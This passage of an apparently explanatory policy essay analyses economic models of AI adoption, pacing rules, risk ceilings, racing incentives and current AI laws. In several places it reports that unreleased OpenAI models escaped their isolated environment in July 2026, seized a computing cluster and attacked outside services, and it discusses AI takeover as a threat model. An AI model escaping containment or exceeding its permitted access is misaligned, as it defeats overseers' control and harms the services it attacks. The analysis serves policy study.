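Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that the damage does grow with the technology. In their model, each industry can keep its old technology or adopt a new one that improves faster but may turn out to have disastrous uses. If the disaster comes, some industries cannot switch back. Society doesn't know whether a disaster lies ahead, but it becomes more optimistic with every year that passes without one. If μ is the chance that there will be a disaster and λ is the yearly rate at which it would strike, then

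$$\frac{d\mu}{dt} = -\lambda\mu(1-\mu).$$

If μ starts at 20% and λ is 5%, μ falls to about 8% after 20 quiet years and 3% after 40. An industry should adopt the technology once a year's gain from using it exceeds the expected loss from being stuck with it. The least dangerous industries therefore adopt it first, and the others follow at an increasing pace.

Acemoglu and Lensman give an example in which half of industries cannot switch back to the old technology and the damage from a disaster is one to five times an industry's output. The old technology improves by 2% a year. Full adoption of the new one should take about 40 years if it improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it improves by 3.8%. Faster growth is a reason to adopt more slowly because it makes a disaster worse, and because a short delay matters little when most of the benefits lie far in the future. If the damage is small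 compared with the benefits, faster growth is instead a reason to adopt sooner.

Adoption is this slow partly because the new technology starts out no better than the old one, so there is nothing to gain from it at first. By their formula, the first industry should adopt the faster-growing technology after about 9 years and the slower-growing one after about 18. AI is already useful, so these numbers are a poor guide to how long anyone should wait to adopt it.

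The more important assumption is that people learn about the danger at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology. Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, assumes that people discover harms only through use, and discover them sooner when use is wider. That assumption generally favors faster adoption, especially if people can stop using AI when it proves harmful.

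A simplified version of Gans's model shows why. Suppose AI brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods, but there is a 30% chance that it is harmful and also does damage of 4 in each period it is used. Using it for one period has an expected value of −0.2. But that period reveals whether AI is harmful, so people can stop if it is and keep using it if it isn't. The 70% chance of a safe second period adds 0.7, which brings the total to 0.5, so they should try it. Being able to learn this way raises the chance of harm below which AI is worth trying from 25% to 40%.

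If people cannot stop using AI once they start, learning makes optimists more careful and some pessimists bolder. With the same benefit and damage, someone who puts the chance of harm at 20% should begin with two-thirds of the possible uses instead of all of them. Someone who puts it at 28% should begin with about 43% of the uses instead of none.

Which assumption fits AI depends on the harm. Gans argues that testing before release works well for drugs but less well for technologies whose effects depend on how people respond. Researchers cannot easily measure in a laboratory how a chatbot affects students' motivation over several years. In Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, he recommends running small-scale experiments while the damage can still be limited, instead of a pause.

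A small experiment is much less attractive if it can cause the whole loss. In the opening example, suppose the developer launches a tenth of the uses now and the rest one period later if all goes well. If a tenth of the uses risks only a tenth of the loss, this plan is worth 64.8, nearly as much as a perfect test. If the trial can trigger the full loss of 400, the plan is worth −7.2. The harm from scams, bad medical advice and lost jobs mostly grows with the number of uses, so Gans's argument is strong for these risks, but it is weak for an AI that escapes human control, because a single copy might cause the whole loss.

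Even private tests carry some of this risk. According to the think tank IFP, unreleased OpenAI models broke out of their isolated environment in July 2026, took over a company computing cluster and attacked outside services. People learned something important from the incident without a public launch, but it was not harmless.

Koh and Sanguanmoo's model in *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) allows for both kinds of learning. A company decides how far to scale up a technology that it cannot scale back down. It knows at least as much as the regulator, but it gives the gains more weight relative to the harm than society does. Their solution is an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far the company may scale up in each period. The regulator adjusts future caps as it learns, and the company faces no penalty for scaling up within the cap.

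The cap works even though the regulator doesn't know what the company knows. If a company that is more willing to take risks than society still chooses to go slower than the cap allows, it has probably learned something worrying, and society benefits from its restraint. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that this policy gives the best guaranteed result, whatever the company knows and however reckless it is. Of the policies that give this guarantee, it is the only one a regulator would have no reason to abandon later.

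However, the guarantee is only that society does at least as well as if the regulator had controlled the technology itself, using only its own information. So a regulator that knows very little could still set a terrible cap. Koh and Sanguanmoo do not say where the limits should be, and they assume that the regulator can see how far the company has scaled.

They also judge that a 2023 open letter asking laboratories to pause work on systems more powerful than GPT-4 now looks premature. In their view, later systems did no significant harm and taught people a great deal. This is a fair point, but a few years without a disaster are weak evidence about the risk of a rare one. By Acemoglu and Lensman's formula, three such years would lower a 20% chance of disaster only to about 18%.

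### Precaution and regret

All these models need probabilities, which nobody can confidently give for AI. The precautionary principle is a popular way to decide without them, but some versions are much stronger than others. The 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment says that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. The Wingspread Declaration, issued by scientists, officials and activists in 1998, goes much further and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity.

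Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, objects that the strong version of the principle "leads in no direction at all". Inaction creates risks too, so a rule against creating risks forbids every option. For example, a hospital may harm patients by adopting an unproven diagnostic AI or by refusing it. Sunstein thinks the principle seems to give guidance only because people notice some risks and overlook others. In particular, they dislike losing what they have much more than they dislike missing a gain.

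The objection is convincing against the strong version, but it does not show that the risks on both sides are equal. It also mostly does not apply to the Rio version, because "cost-effective" already requires people to count what a measure costs.

Minimax regret, a rule that the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, counts missed benefits without needing probabilities. The regret of a choice is the difference between its result and the best result that was possible, given how things turned out. The rule is to choose the option whose largest regret is smallest. The table applies it to the opening example, assuming a perfect test and a flaw that nobody can repair.

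| Choice | Regret if AI is safe | Regret if AI is unsafe | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch now | 0 | 400 | 400 |
| Wait and test | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Never launch | 100 | 0 | 100 |

Minimax regret strongly favors waiting and ranks never launching poorly, because never launching could give up the whole benefit. The rule therefore avoids Sunstein's objection. But it ignores probabilities even when people know something about them. Waiting would still be the best choice under the rule if the chance of a flaw were one in a billion, whereas expected value favors launching now whenever that chance is below about 2.4%. The result also depends on which disasters people include in the table, so someone could justify almost any delay by imagining a bad enough one. Minimax regret is a poor substitute for estimating, but it is a useful check on a decision when estimates differ widely.

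### What excessive caution has cost

Opponents of precaution cite nuclear power more often than any other example. After the Fukushima accident in Japan in 2011, Germany quickly closed eight of its 17 reactors. The economists Jarvis, Deschênes and Jha estimated in 2019 that coal plants replaced much of the lost electricity and that the extra air pollution killed about 1,100 people a year. This harm was much larger than even generous estimates of the harm Germany avoided from nuclear accidents and waste.

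*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) makes the broader claim that regulation kept nuclear power expensive, and that air pollution has probably killed hundreds of thousands of people whom cheaper nuclear power could have saved. This claim is harder to establish because construction problems, cheap fossil fuels and slow growth in electricity demand also discouraged new reactors, and nobody can observe how many reactors lighter regulation would have produced.

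The comparison works well for AI that would replace something known to be deadly, such as slow or inaccurate diagnosis, but less well for the most advanced systems. Engineers had decades of experience with reactors when Germany closed its plants. Other countries could still close or improve their reactors after the Chernobyl disaster, but they would have no such chance after a catastrophe from AI.

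Drug approvals give a more direct measure of the effects of delay. In 1992, the US Congress let the Food and Drug Administration charge companies fees and use the money to hire more reviewers. Review times roughly halved over the following decade. Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that faster access to drugs saved the equivalent of at least 140,000 years of life. They put the harm from drugs later withdrawn as unsafe at no more than about 56,000 years, so the old delays had evidently done more harm than they prevented.

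The same agency's caution had also prevented a disaster in the early 1960s, when its reviewer Frances Kelsey refused to approve thalidomide without better evidence of safety. The drug caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 babies, mostly in countries that had allowed it.

Drugs resemble AI products whose harm falls on their users and whose sale regulators can stop. But regulators can test a drug on a few thousand volunteers and withdraw it if it fails, while an AI that has copied itself onto other people's computers may be impossible to withdraw. The 1992 reform is still encouraging, because much of the delay came from a shortage of staff, and Congress reduced that delay without formally lowering the standard of proof.

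These two cases can't show that governments are usually too cautious, because critics of caution chose them. Sunstein also cites a collection of cases in which governments acted too slowly, including asbestos and sulfur dioxide.

### Preparing to regulate

Winter and Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now but quickly build the ability to regulate well, an approach they call "radical optionality". Governments would hire experts, test models themselves, protect employees who reveal dangers, help laboratories guard against theft, and require leading companies to report on their models. One American reporting rule, since abandoned, would have required about five companies to email the government every few months.

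They distrust detailed early rules because governments predict technology badly. A California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had built a leading model from a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million.

Radical optionality is "radical" mainly in its budget. An April 2026 draft called for "an almost unlimited amount" of public money and political effort. The final wording, quoted by Clark (2026) in *Import AI 456*, is "an extraordinary amount". Winter and Bullock argue that even a 5% chance of some improvement would justify the cost of a measure a thousand times over. That follows only if the improvement is large enough, but the case for spending more doesn't depend on their claim. IFP recommends a yearly budget of at least $84 million for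 the US government's AI testing center. At $10 million per life, spending $84 million for a year is worth the cost to Americans if it lowers the chance of everyone dying by one in 40 million.

The most serious objection is that the government may learn of a danger and still act too late. Bullock (2026) accepts that the strategy will not go far enough for people confident that strict rules would do more good than harm. Congress passed only 27 laws in 2023. IFP reports that the length of the software tasks AI can handle doubles roughly every seven months. At that rate, it would grow about sixfold if a bill took 18 months to pass. In the opening example, a perfect test that the government acts on only half the time is worth 32, no more than a test that misses half the flaws.

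Broad emergency powers would allow a faster response, but Winter and Bullock decline to recommend them because governments could use them against critics or rivals. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, supports their proposals but doubts that modest powers would stay modest, because a determined government can usually find a more forceful use for them.

Legislators could shorten the delay by passing a rule now that takes effect only if AI crosses a stated threshold. Winter and Bullock suggest such rules. IFP proposes a milder version, in which companies that automate too much of their own AI research would get incentives to move staff and computing power to safety work or useful applications. A clear threshold would also leave officials less room to abuse their powers. But someone has to choose it before the danger is well understood, and Winter and Bullock think governments are bad at that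 kind of prediction.

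## Rules for AI laboratories: computing power, speed and risk ceilings

A government that wants to slow AI development has to choose something inspectors can measure. In summer 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to pace automated AI development. A week later, *How to pace the US frontier*, by a small forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, proposed four rules the government could start with at home. The group calls the proposals tentative.

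| Rule | Example | What inspectors would check |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | All computing power serves customers | That no chips train or improve models |
| Minimum shares | 70% of computing power for customers, 25% for published safety research | What the company uses its chips for |
| Older models for research | AI may help with AI research only if its training ended at least nine months ago | Which models the researchers use |
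| Risk ceiling | Each company creates less than a 1% existential risk a month | Independent estimates of the risk |

The group sees the pause as a stopgap because it is the easiest rule to enforce. The government would then switch to minimum shares or a limit on research models, and move to a risk ceiling once it had competent assessors.

Companies could meet a minimum share of computing power for safety research the same way they could meet a spending pledge, by relabeling other work. To discourage this, the group would require them to publish the code and results. A company that used this computing power for capability research, which makes models more powerful, would then pay the whole cost and share the benefit with its competitors. But companies might keep their best methods out of any work they had to publish, which would make the safety research less useful. The group would therefore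 start with a share of about 5% and raise it only if the research seemed to be improving safety.

The limit on research models is meant to slow the feedback loop in which AI helps build better AI. The limit slows progress a lot if this feedback is strong but very little if it is weak, so people who doubt that AI will soon improve itself rapidly have little reason to oppose it.

The group likes the risk ceiling best because it rewards safety directly. A company could stay below the ceiling by slowing down, withdrawing a model that misbehaves, or choosing a less efficient design that people understand better. However, the risk estimates would be partly subjective. Companies would press the assessors for low estimates, and a government could use high ones to punish a company it disliked.

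A ceiling of 1% a month still allows a large total risk. In the group's worked example, AI developed at full speed takes 18 months to go from automating all software engineering to beating top experts at nearly all mental work, with a 75% chance that it irreversibly takes over. The ceiling would cut that chance to about 40%. If three companies each create a 1% risk every month, the total risk is about 42% over 18 months, and nearly 60% if the rule lengthens the period to 30 months. A monthly ceiling therefore needs a cap on total risk too. American aviation rules, by comparison, allow a one-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophic failure per flight hour.

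### Amodei's plan and Anthropic's commitments

In his September essay, Amodei argued for slowing down because AI that helps build its successors has recently sped up progress, and because OpenAI's models attacked outside services in the July incident. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of AI agents with equally bad aims could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous ones, but he now expects that an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk.

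His plan begins with outside evaluators who work inside each leading company with the same access as employees. AI companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of development, with their governments' support. Those governments would also seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. He doesn't want development to stop, partly because authoritarian states might then build the most powerful AI first.

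*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the most advanced models. The speed limit would make a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to help build later ones, and a government agency could lengthen the wait.

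Anthropic has adopted parts of this voluntarily. It has begun working with embedded evaluators and has paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, 2026). It also moved the start of its next model's training from November to January. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei's view that six weeks is "very substantial" when American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. But the company's own waiting period is only 14 days, and *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (Reuters, 2026) attributes the gap between 14 days and 60 to competitive pressure.

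These delays all fall far short of an extra year or two. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the waiting periods in the AI Futures Project's forecasting model. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delays were this short because researchers keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly weaker. Even if Anthropic's six-week delay were added in full to those 37 days, the total would be about 11 weeks. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, estimated a similar 84 days, assuming six more generations of models. He also argued that a company that might destroy the world should stop, regardless of what its rivals do. According to ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls,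 group says* (2026), Anthropic was developing AI twice as fast in November as a year earlier.

The 14-day wait may still be useful as a trial. If a company cannot keep a new model out of its own research for two weeks, a law requiring a 90-day wait will be hard to enforce.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects that a company leader should not be deciding the pace at all. Karpf thinks Amodei's concern is sincere but notes that Anthropic is winning the race, that every part of the plan benefits it, and that it can revise its promises whenever they get in the way. Bank supervision works because the law requires it and heavy fines enforce it. Evaluators without that legal power, working beside much better-paid Anthropic staff, would soon be applying for jobs there. Karpf compares such evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the auditor that approved Enron's accounts.

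The objection is strong against voluntary commitments but weaker against the November essay, which calls for binding law. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the essay also supports letting states go further than federal rules in most areas and keeping companies liable for harm even when they comply. OpenAI said in June that no single laboratory or company should decide the pace (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Even if legislators believe both companies, they still have to choose a rule, and for that they need some idea of how each rule would affect the risk.

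### What a risk ceiling requires

The economist Li Gan has built the most detailed model of these rules. In Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, a laboratory divides its computing power among customers, capability research and safety research. Capability, $F$, rises from 0, when AI automates software engineering, to 1, when it beats top experts at nearly everything. The hazard of catastrophe in any month is

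$$\lambda = \left[h(F) + k(F)\,\frac{dF}{dt}\right]e^{-S}.$$

The two terms in brackets correspond to state risk and transition risk. State hazard, $h(F)$, comes from operating a model and builds up with every month of use. Step hazard, the term with $k(F)$, comes from advancing to a stronger model and depends on how much capability rises, regardless of how long the rise takes. $S$ is the stock of safety knowledge, which lowers both hazards for every later model.

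In the main scenario, the laboratory's computing power doubles every six months. At full speed, half of it goes to capability research, 45% to customers and 5% to safety research. Each month of safety research at that level removes 8.3% of all later hazard. The risk of catastrophe over the 18 months is 75%, and three-quarters of the cumulative hazard comes in the last three months, when models are most capable and improving fastest.

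Suppose a regulator promises to keep the hazard for each of three companies at or below about 1.6% a month, and to delay no advance by more than 12 months, so that a foreign rival cannot overtake. Without safety knowledge, the state hazard of the final model would be 57 times the ceiling, so researchers would have to halve it about 5.84 times. If all computing power went to safety research, each halving would take 2.94 months, for a total of 17.2 months. The laboratory has 30 months, the original 18 plus the permitted 12. If safety productivity is less than 17.2/30, or 0.57, of the assumed value, the regulator cannot keep both promises under any rule.

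Gan also describes a rule that does keep them. The laboratory devotes all its computing power to safety research for a year. By the end of that year it has four times as much computing power, so it can repeat the original 18 months of development with an eighth of its chips instead of half. If the rest also goes to safety, the rule works as long as productivity is at least 0.69 of the assumed value. Nobody knows whether any rule would work between 0.57 and 0.69.

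| Rule | Productivity needed | Customer services lost over five years | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | none | none | 75% |
| A year of safety research, then all spare computing power for safety | 0.69 | 13% | 8% (2% at the assumed productivity) |
| 7.5 months of safety research, then 40% for safety | 1 | 4.1% | 8% |

Comparing 75% with 8% slightly understates the benefit of the stricter rule. The 8% applies if productivity is only 0.69 of the assumed value, and by Gan's formulas the risk at full speed would then be about 88%.

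The five-year loss of 13% understates the effect on customers, who would receive nothing for 30 months. The loss is that low only because services become so much better and more plentiful afterward. It's hard to imagine a government switching off AI for hospitals and businesses for that long, so the rule with the smaller loss is more realistic, but it works only if safety research is at least as productive as Gan assumes.

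If a catastrophe would end all services, customers in this scenario should still prefer the stricter rule, because they could expect about three times as many services in total under it. If the risk at full speed were only 5%, they could expect fewer services with the rule than without it.

All these figures rest on judgments by the AI Futures Project, which offered them "for the sake of example" and said it was highly uncertain. The group supplied the 18 months, the 75%, the number of companies and the year of permitted delay. Gan then calculated safety productivity from the group's guess that a risk ceiling would cut the 75% to 40%, treating that regime as a 12-month pause at the start, so the 0.57 also depends on a guess.

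The method is more useful than the numbers because a regulator can use it with different judgments. If the risk at full speed were 25% and the ceiling stayed the same, the required productivity would fall from 0.57 to about 0.35. If the regulator could not rule out a productivity near zero, no strict ceiling would be possible at any realistic deadline.

### When slowing down raises the risk

Slower development can raise the risk if people learn nothing in the extra time. Suppose an advance in capability brings a state hazard of 1% a month and a total step hazard of 10%. If the advance takes 10 months, the cumulative hazard is 0.10 + 0.10, or 0.20, which is an 18% chance of catastrophe. If it takes 20 months and the laboratory learns nothing, the cumulative hazard is 0.30 and the chance is 26%, because the step is as dangerous as before and people spend twice as long with models that might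 fail. In this example, going slower reduces the risk only if each month of safety research removes more than about 10% of all later hazard.

Gan finds the same effect with minimum shares. If the minimums leave 7.7% of computing power for capability research, development takes 30 months instead of 18. When safety research achieves nothing, these minimums raise the risk of catastrophe from 75% to about 80%. A rule that makes researchers use older models raises it to about 92%, because it adds most of its extra time near the end, when models are most dangerous.

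A 12-month pause at the start lowers the risk to about 70% even if nobody learns anything from it. Early models are fairly safe to operate, and the laboratory's computing power quadruples while it waits, so it later gets through the dangerous levels faster. I would not count on this benefit, because it assumes that moving faster doesn't make each step more dangerous.

The best time to pause depends on what researchers can learn from early models. Bostrom recommended waiting until a powerful system exists, and the AI Futures Project thinks time is most valuable late in development, when AI can help with safety research. In Gan's main scenario, a 12-month pause that moves research computing power to safety works best at the start, when it cuts the risk from 75% to 15%. If safety research becomes three times as productive over time and half of early knowledge stops being useful, the pause works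 best after about nine months.

Starting a pause too early seems to be a smaller mistake than starting it too late. If Bostrom is right about how researchers learn, an immediate pause leaves a risk of 30% instead of 27%. If he is wrong, waiting nine months leaves a risk of about 24% instead of 15%, by Gan's formula. After about 17 months, a pause does more harm than good in the main scenario, because the model in use is already very dangerous and little development remains that new knowledge could make safer.

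### Who should give up the computing power

Extra safety research can take computing power from customers or from capability research. In the paper on allocating computing power, Gan compares how much each option reduces the hazard for a given loss of services to customers. Taking it from customers keeps new models on schedule but limits how much people can use AI in the meantime. Taking it from capability research gives safety researchers more time before each advance, but customers wait longer for better models.

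Whether customers alone should give up computing power, or capability research should too, depends on what happens to capability research's chips when development ends and it no longer needs them. If customers can use those chips immediately, they lose a lot with every month of delay, so they lose less by giving up some computing power earlier. If the chips are unsuitable for serving customers, delay does less harm, and capability research should give up some computing power as well. In the main scenario, customers alone should give up computing power if they end up with more than 63.5% of the total.

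When the computing power comes from customer services, customers should give up a larger share early, because knowledge gained early protects more of what follows and computing power becomes more valuable to them as models improve. If they lose 11.5% of the services they would have had during those 18 months, roughly two months' worth, the risk falls from 75% to 51%. If the risk at full speed is 25% instead, it falls to 14%. Cutting capability research as well would lower the risk by less than one more percentage point.

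So a government could reduce the risk considerably without delaying any advances, which weakens the claim that safety must postpone AI's benefits. But a 51% risk is still appalling, and reducing it much further would require some cuts to capability research. At least one leading laboratory may already be in that position, because it spends most of its computing budget on uses other than serving paying customers. If those uses are mainly capability research, slowing the research is the cheaper option.

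### Why competitors race

These results assume that a laboratory follows the rule, but a laboratory with rivals has reasons not to. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model companies that divide limited resources between safety and speed in building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Putting more resources into speed improves a company's chance of building AGI first but leaves less for safety. If the same total resources are split among more companies, a larger share goes to speed and the chance of disaster rises. Above a certain market size, companies race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them.

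A small example shows how that can be rational. Two companies each decide whether to race. The winner gains 100 if AI goes well, and if both race, each is equally likely to win. The chance of catastrophe is 50% if one company races and 60% if both do. A catastrophe causes both companies a loss, and the table gives a company's expected result for different sizes of that loss.

| Loss to each company | Both race | Race alone | Stop while the other races | Both stop | What they do |
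|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | −10 | 25 | −25 | 0 | Both race |
| 150 | −70 | −25 | −75 | 0 | Both race or both stop |
| 300 | −160 | −100 | −150 | 0 | Both stop |

With a loss of 150, even a company with no competitors would lose by building AI. But if the other company is racing, stopping is slightly worse than joining in. Neither company wants to race if it is sure the other has stopped, so an agreement that both can verify needs no penalties. With a loss of 50, each company would break the agreement unless it was enforced.

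Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find the same pattern when two companies choose their speed continuously and disaster becomes possible once capability gets ahead of safety. Companies always race when the danger is low, may either race or hold back when it is moderate, and hold back when it is high. Faster safety progress also favors restraint because companies gain more by waiting, and higher profits along the way favor it because companies have more to lose. But restraint is harder to sustain if companies can hide what their unreleased models can do. This difficulty is probably the best argument for embedded evaluators, even if Karpf is right that they cannot discipline their host company.

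In such a race, each company's behavior depends on how dangerous it believes AI to be. A company that thinks the risk is small behaves as in the top row, whatever the others believe. The member least worried about the risk is therefore likely to limit how strong a voluntary agreement can be.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much difference a common rule would make. In the paper's model, three racing laboratories finish in 18 months, with a 75% risk of catastrophe. A rule setting the same research share for all of them, chosen to maximize their joint payoff, would extend the time to 69 months and reduce the risk to about 4%. Requiring every laboratory to devote 25% of its computing power to safety, without limiting speed, would lower the risk only to about 54%. The model also predicts that the voluntary accord six AI and chip companies signed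 at the White House in September 2026 will not slow the race, because it provides for safety audits but has no provisions on speed.

Gan assumed that racing laboratories put half their computing power into research, then calculated how strongly they must care about winning to do so. The model therefore does not prove that competition causes the rush. The calculation also has no solution if the risk at full speed is below about 12%, so the model cannot describe a race among people who accept the estimates of 5% or 10% that researchers typically give in surveys. The 69-month figure also leaves out what customers would lose by waiting.

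One laboratory's restraint achieves much less than a common rule, because its rivals slow down only partly. Amodei replies that good practices spread. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice drew them to Anthropic, and says those companies then take more interest in that practice. Mowshowitz accepts this but points out that a leading company also draws its rivals into a faster race toward superintelligence. Recruits are more likely to reward a company for publishing safety tests than for falling behind. Fortune (2026) reported that in June Anthropic backed a pause only if well-resourced laboratories in several countries agreed to stop under the same conditions.

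Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that mergers, limits on resources, binding commitments and a cautious public competitor can each help in some circumstances. Mergers would reduce the number of competing laboratories but concentrate power over AI in fewer hands. In Gan's race model, if every laboratory immediately published its capability research, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the coordinated pace. In practice, laboratories would keep secrets, and foreign rivals could use the published research.

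### When a lead can be spent on safety

A laboratory or country that is ahead can use its lead to make AI safer before it launches. Suppose its system has a risk $P$ of causing a catastrophe, another month of work would lower that risk by $\Delta$, and a rival's system has a risk $R$. If $q$ is the chance that the rival launches first during that month, waiting lowers the overall risk when

$$q < \frac{\Delta}{R - P + \Delta}.$$

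If the leader's risk of causing a catastrophe is 20%, the rival's is 40%, and a month of work lowers the leader's risk by one percentage point, waiting is worthwhile as long as the chance of being overtaken that month is below about 5%. If the rival is just as careful as the leader, waiting always lowers the risk of catastrophe. The leader may still lose a great deal of money by coming second, but its shareholders bear that loss. The argument that a company must hurry because someone worse might win therefore depends on evidence that the rival is more dangerous. That argument is much easier to make about a foreign military program than about a competitor in the same city.

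The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States leads China by four to eight months and that China would need about a year to catch up if American development stopped. It also argues that an American slowdown would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to copy or steal. Amodei wants to keep restricting exports of advanced chips, which would help preserve the lead. If the one-year estimate is right, the United States could impose delays of up to about a year on its own. The 69 months in Gan's race model would add more than four years, which would require China's agreement.

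## What governments require now

No government has adopted a risk ceiling or a speed limit for AI. The laws governments have passed mainly require the largest AI companies to look for dangers, publish their plans for dealing with them and report accidents. The companies still decide how fast to develop AI, and they usually decide whether a model is safe enough to release.

### How regulators weigh costs and benefits

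American agencies have had to compare the costs and benefits of major rules since 1981. An agency estimates what would happen with and without the rule, then converts as many of the differences as it can into money. It values each death prevented at about $10 million, a figure called the value of a statistical life. The European Commission publishes similar assessments with its proposals.

Some effects have no credible price. Under White House guidance from 2003, which the Trump administration restored in 2025, agencies should describe these effects instead of counting them as zero. Such effects sometimes decide whether an agency adopts a rule. In 2014 the Transportation Department required rear-view cameras in new cars, even though it estimated the cost at $546 million or more a year and the benefits it could price at no more than $396 million. One reason was that many of the people killed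 or hurt by reversing cars were small children whose own parents had run them over.

If an agency knows what a rule would cost but not how much harm it would prevent, it can use break-even analysis to calculate how large a reduction in risk would justify the cost. The Department of Homeland Security does this for rules against terrorism, because nobody can say how many attacks a rule will stop.

In 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule, which the government later abandoned, requiring developers of the largest AI models to report on their training plans, safety tests and security. The department estimated that this would take developers 5,000 hours a year in total, or $1 million at an assumed $200 an hour. If preventing a death is worth $10 million, the rule would break even by preventing one every ten years. If its only benefit were to reduce the risk of all 340 million Americans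 dying, it would have to lower the yearly risk by one in 3.4 billion. Even on the superforecasters' estimate of that risk, which works out at about 1 in 20,000 a year, the rule would need to remove only one part in 170,000 of it.

But the reports cost little compared with the delay a stricter rule could cause. If AI adds half a percentage point a year to growth in a $31 trillion economy, and the rule delays that contribution by a month, output would be about $13 billion a year lower than without the rule, or 13,000 times the cost of the reports. To break even, the rule would have to remove about a thirteenth of the risk if the superforecasters are right, but only 1/260 of it if the risk is 1% a decade, as in Jones's baseline. Delay can also lead to deaths, each of which should count at the same $10 million. A one-month delay to a treatment that saves 20,000 people a year would lead to about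 1,700 deaths, equivalent to $17 billion.

Break-even analysis therefore gives a clear answer for the reporting rule, because nearly everyone's estimate of the risk is on the same side of the break-even point. For the stricter rule, the analysis only identifies what people need to debate.

Legislators don't have to do any of this. The European Commission did publish an assessment with its first draft of the AI Act in 2021, but negotiators added the duties for general-purpose models later. American agencies now face an additional test. In 2025 Trump ordered them to find ten rules to repeal for each new one and to reduce the total cost of their rules, with exceptions for areas such as national security. The order limits costs regardless of benefits, so an agency could struggle to adopt a rule even if its benefits were 100 times its costs.

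### The rules as of December 2026

| Measure | Status | Main safety work | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Enforceable for general-purpose models since August 2, 2026 | Test the most advanced models, reduce their risks, report serious incidents | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 1, 2026 | Publish and follow a safety framework, report incidents | Up to $1 million per violation |
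| New York's RAISE Act | Law, but takes effect on January 1, 2027 | Much the same as in California | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Voluntary, dated September 29, 2026 | Internal controls, internal and outside audits, board oversight | None |

None of the four sets a minimum safety investment. The closest is the code of practice that accompanies the EU law, in which companies promise "appropriate" staff, money and computing power for managing risks. Companies could easily game a required minimum, but without one these rules do little about the reasons they spend too little on safety.

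The duties also do not shrink if a company promises larger benefits. Legislators took benefits into account mainly by exempting smaller companies and less advanced models.

The EU AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model, one that can do many different tasks, to document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model that took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train. Providers of these models must test them, including by deliberately trying to make them misbehave, and must assess and reduce the risks, according to activemind.legal's *Article 55*. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists chemical and biological attacks, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control among these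 risks. Most of the companies concerned have signed the code of practice to show that they comply, according to the Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission can request that a company reduce a risk, restrict a model or withdraw it. A company can be fined for refusing, or for withholding information or access to the model, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. The maximum fine may be too low to deter a company that is rushing to release a model. Suppose a company has annual sales of $50 billion and a new model would raise them by a fifth. A two-month delay would cost it about $1.7 billion in sales, slightly more than the maximum fine of $1.5 billion. Continued refusal could presumably bring further fines.

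The Commission also has few people to do the work. Its model evaluation unit had 36 staff just before enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030. An official told Tech Policy Press that the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these duties, intends to keep up a "constructive dialogue" with companies.

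It is also unclear how much the Act covers work inside laboratories. It exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, but it also requires providers of the most advanced models to address risks that come from development. This could matter a great deal, because the OpenAI models that attacked outside services in July were unreleased.

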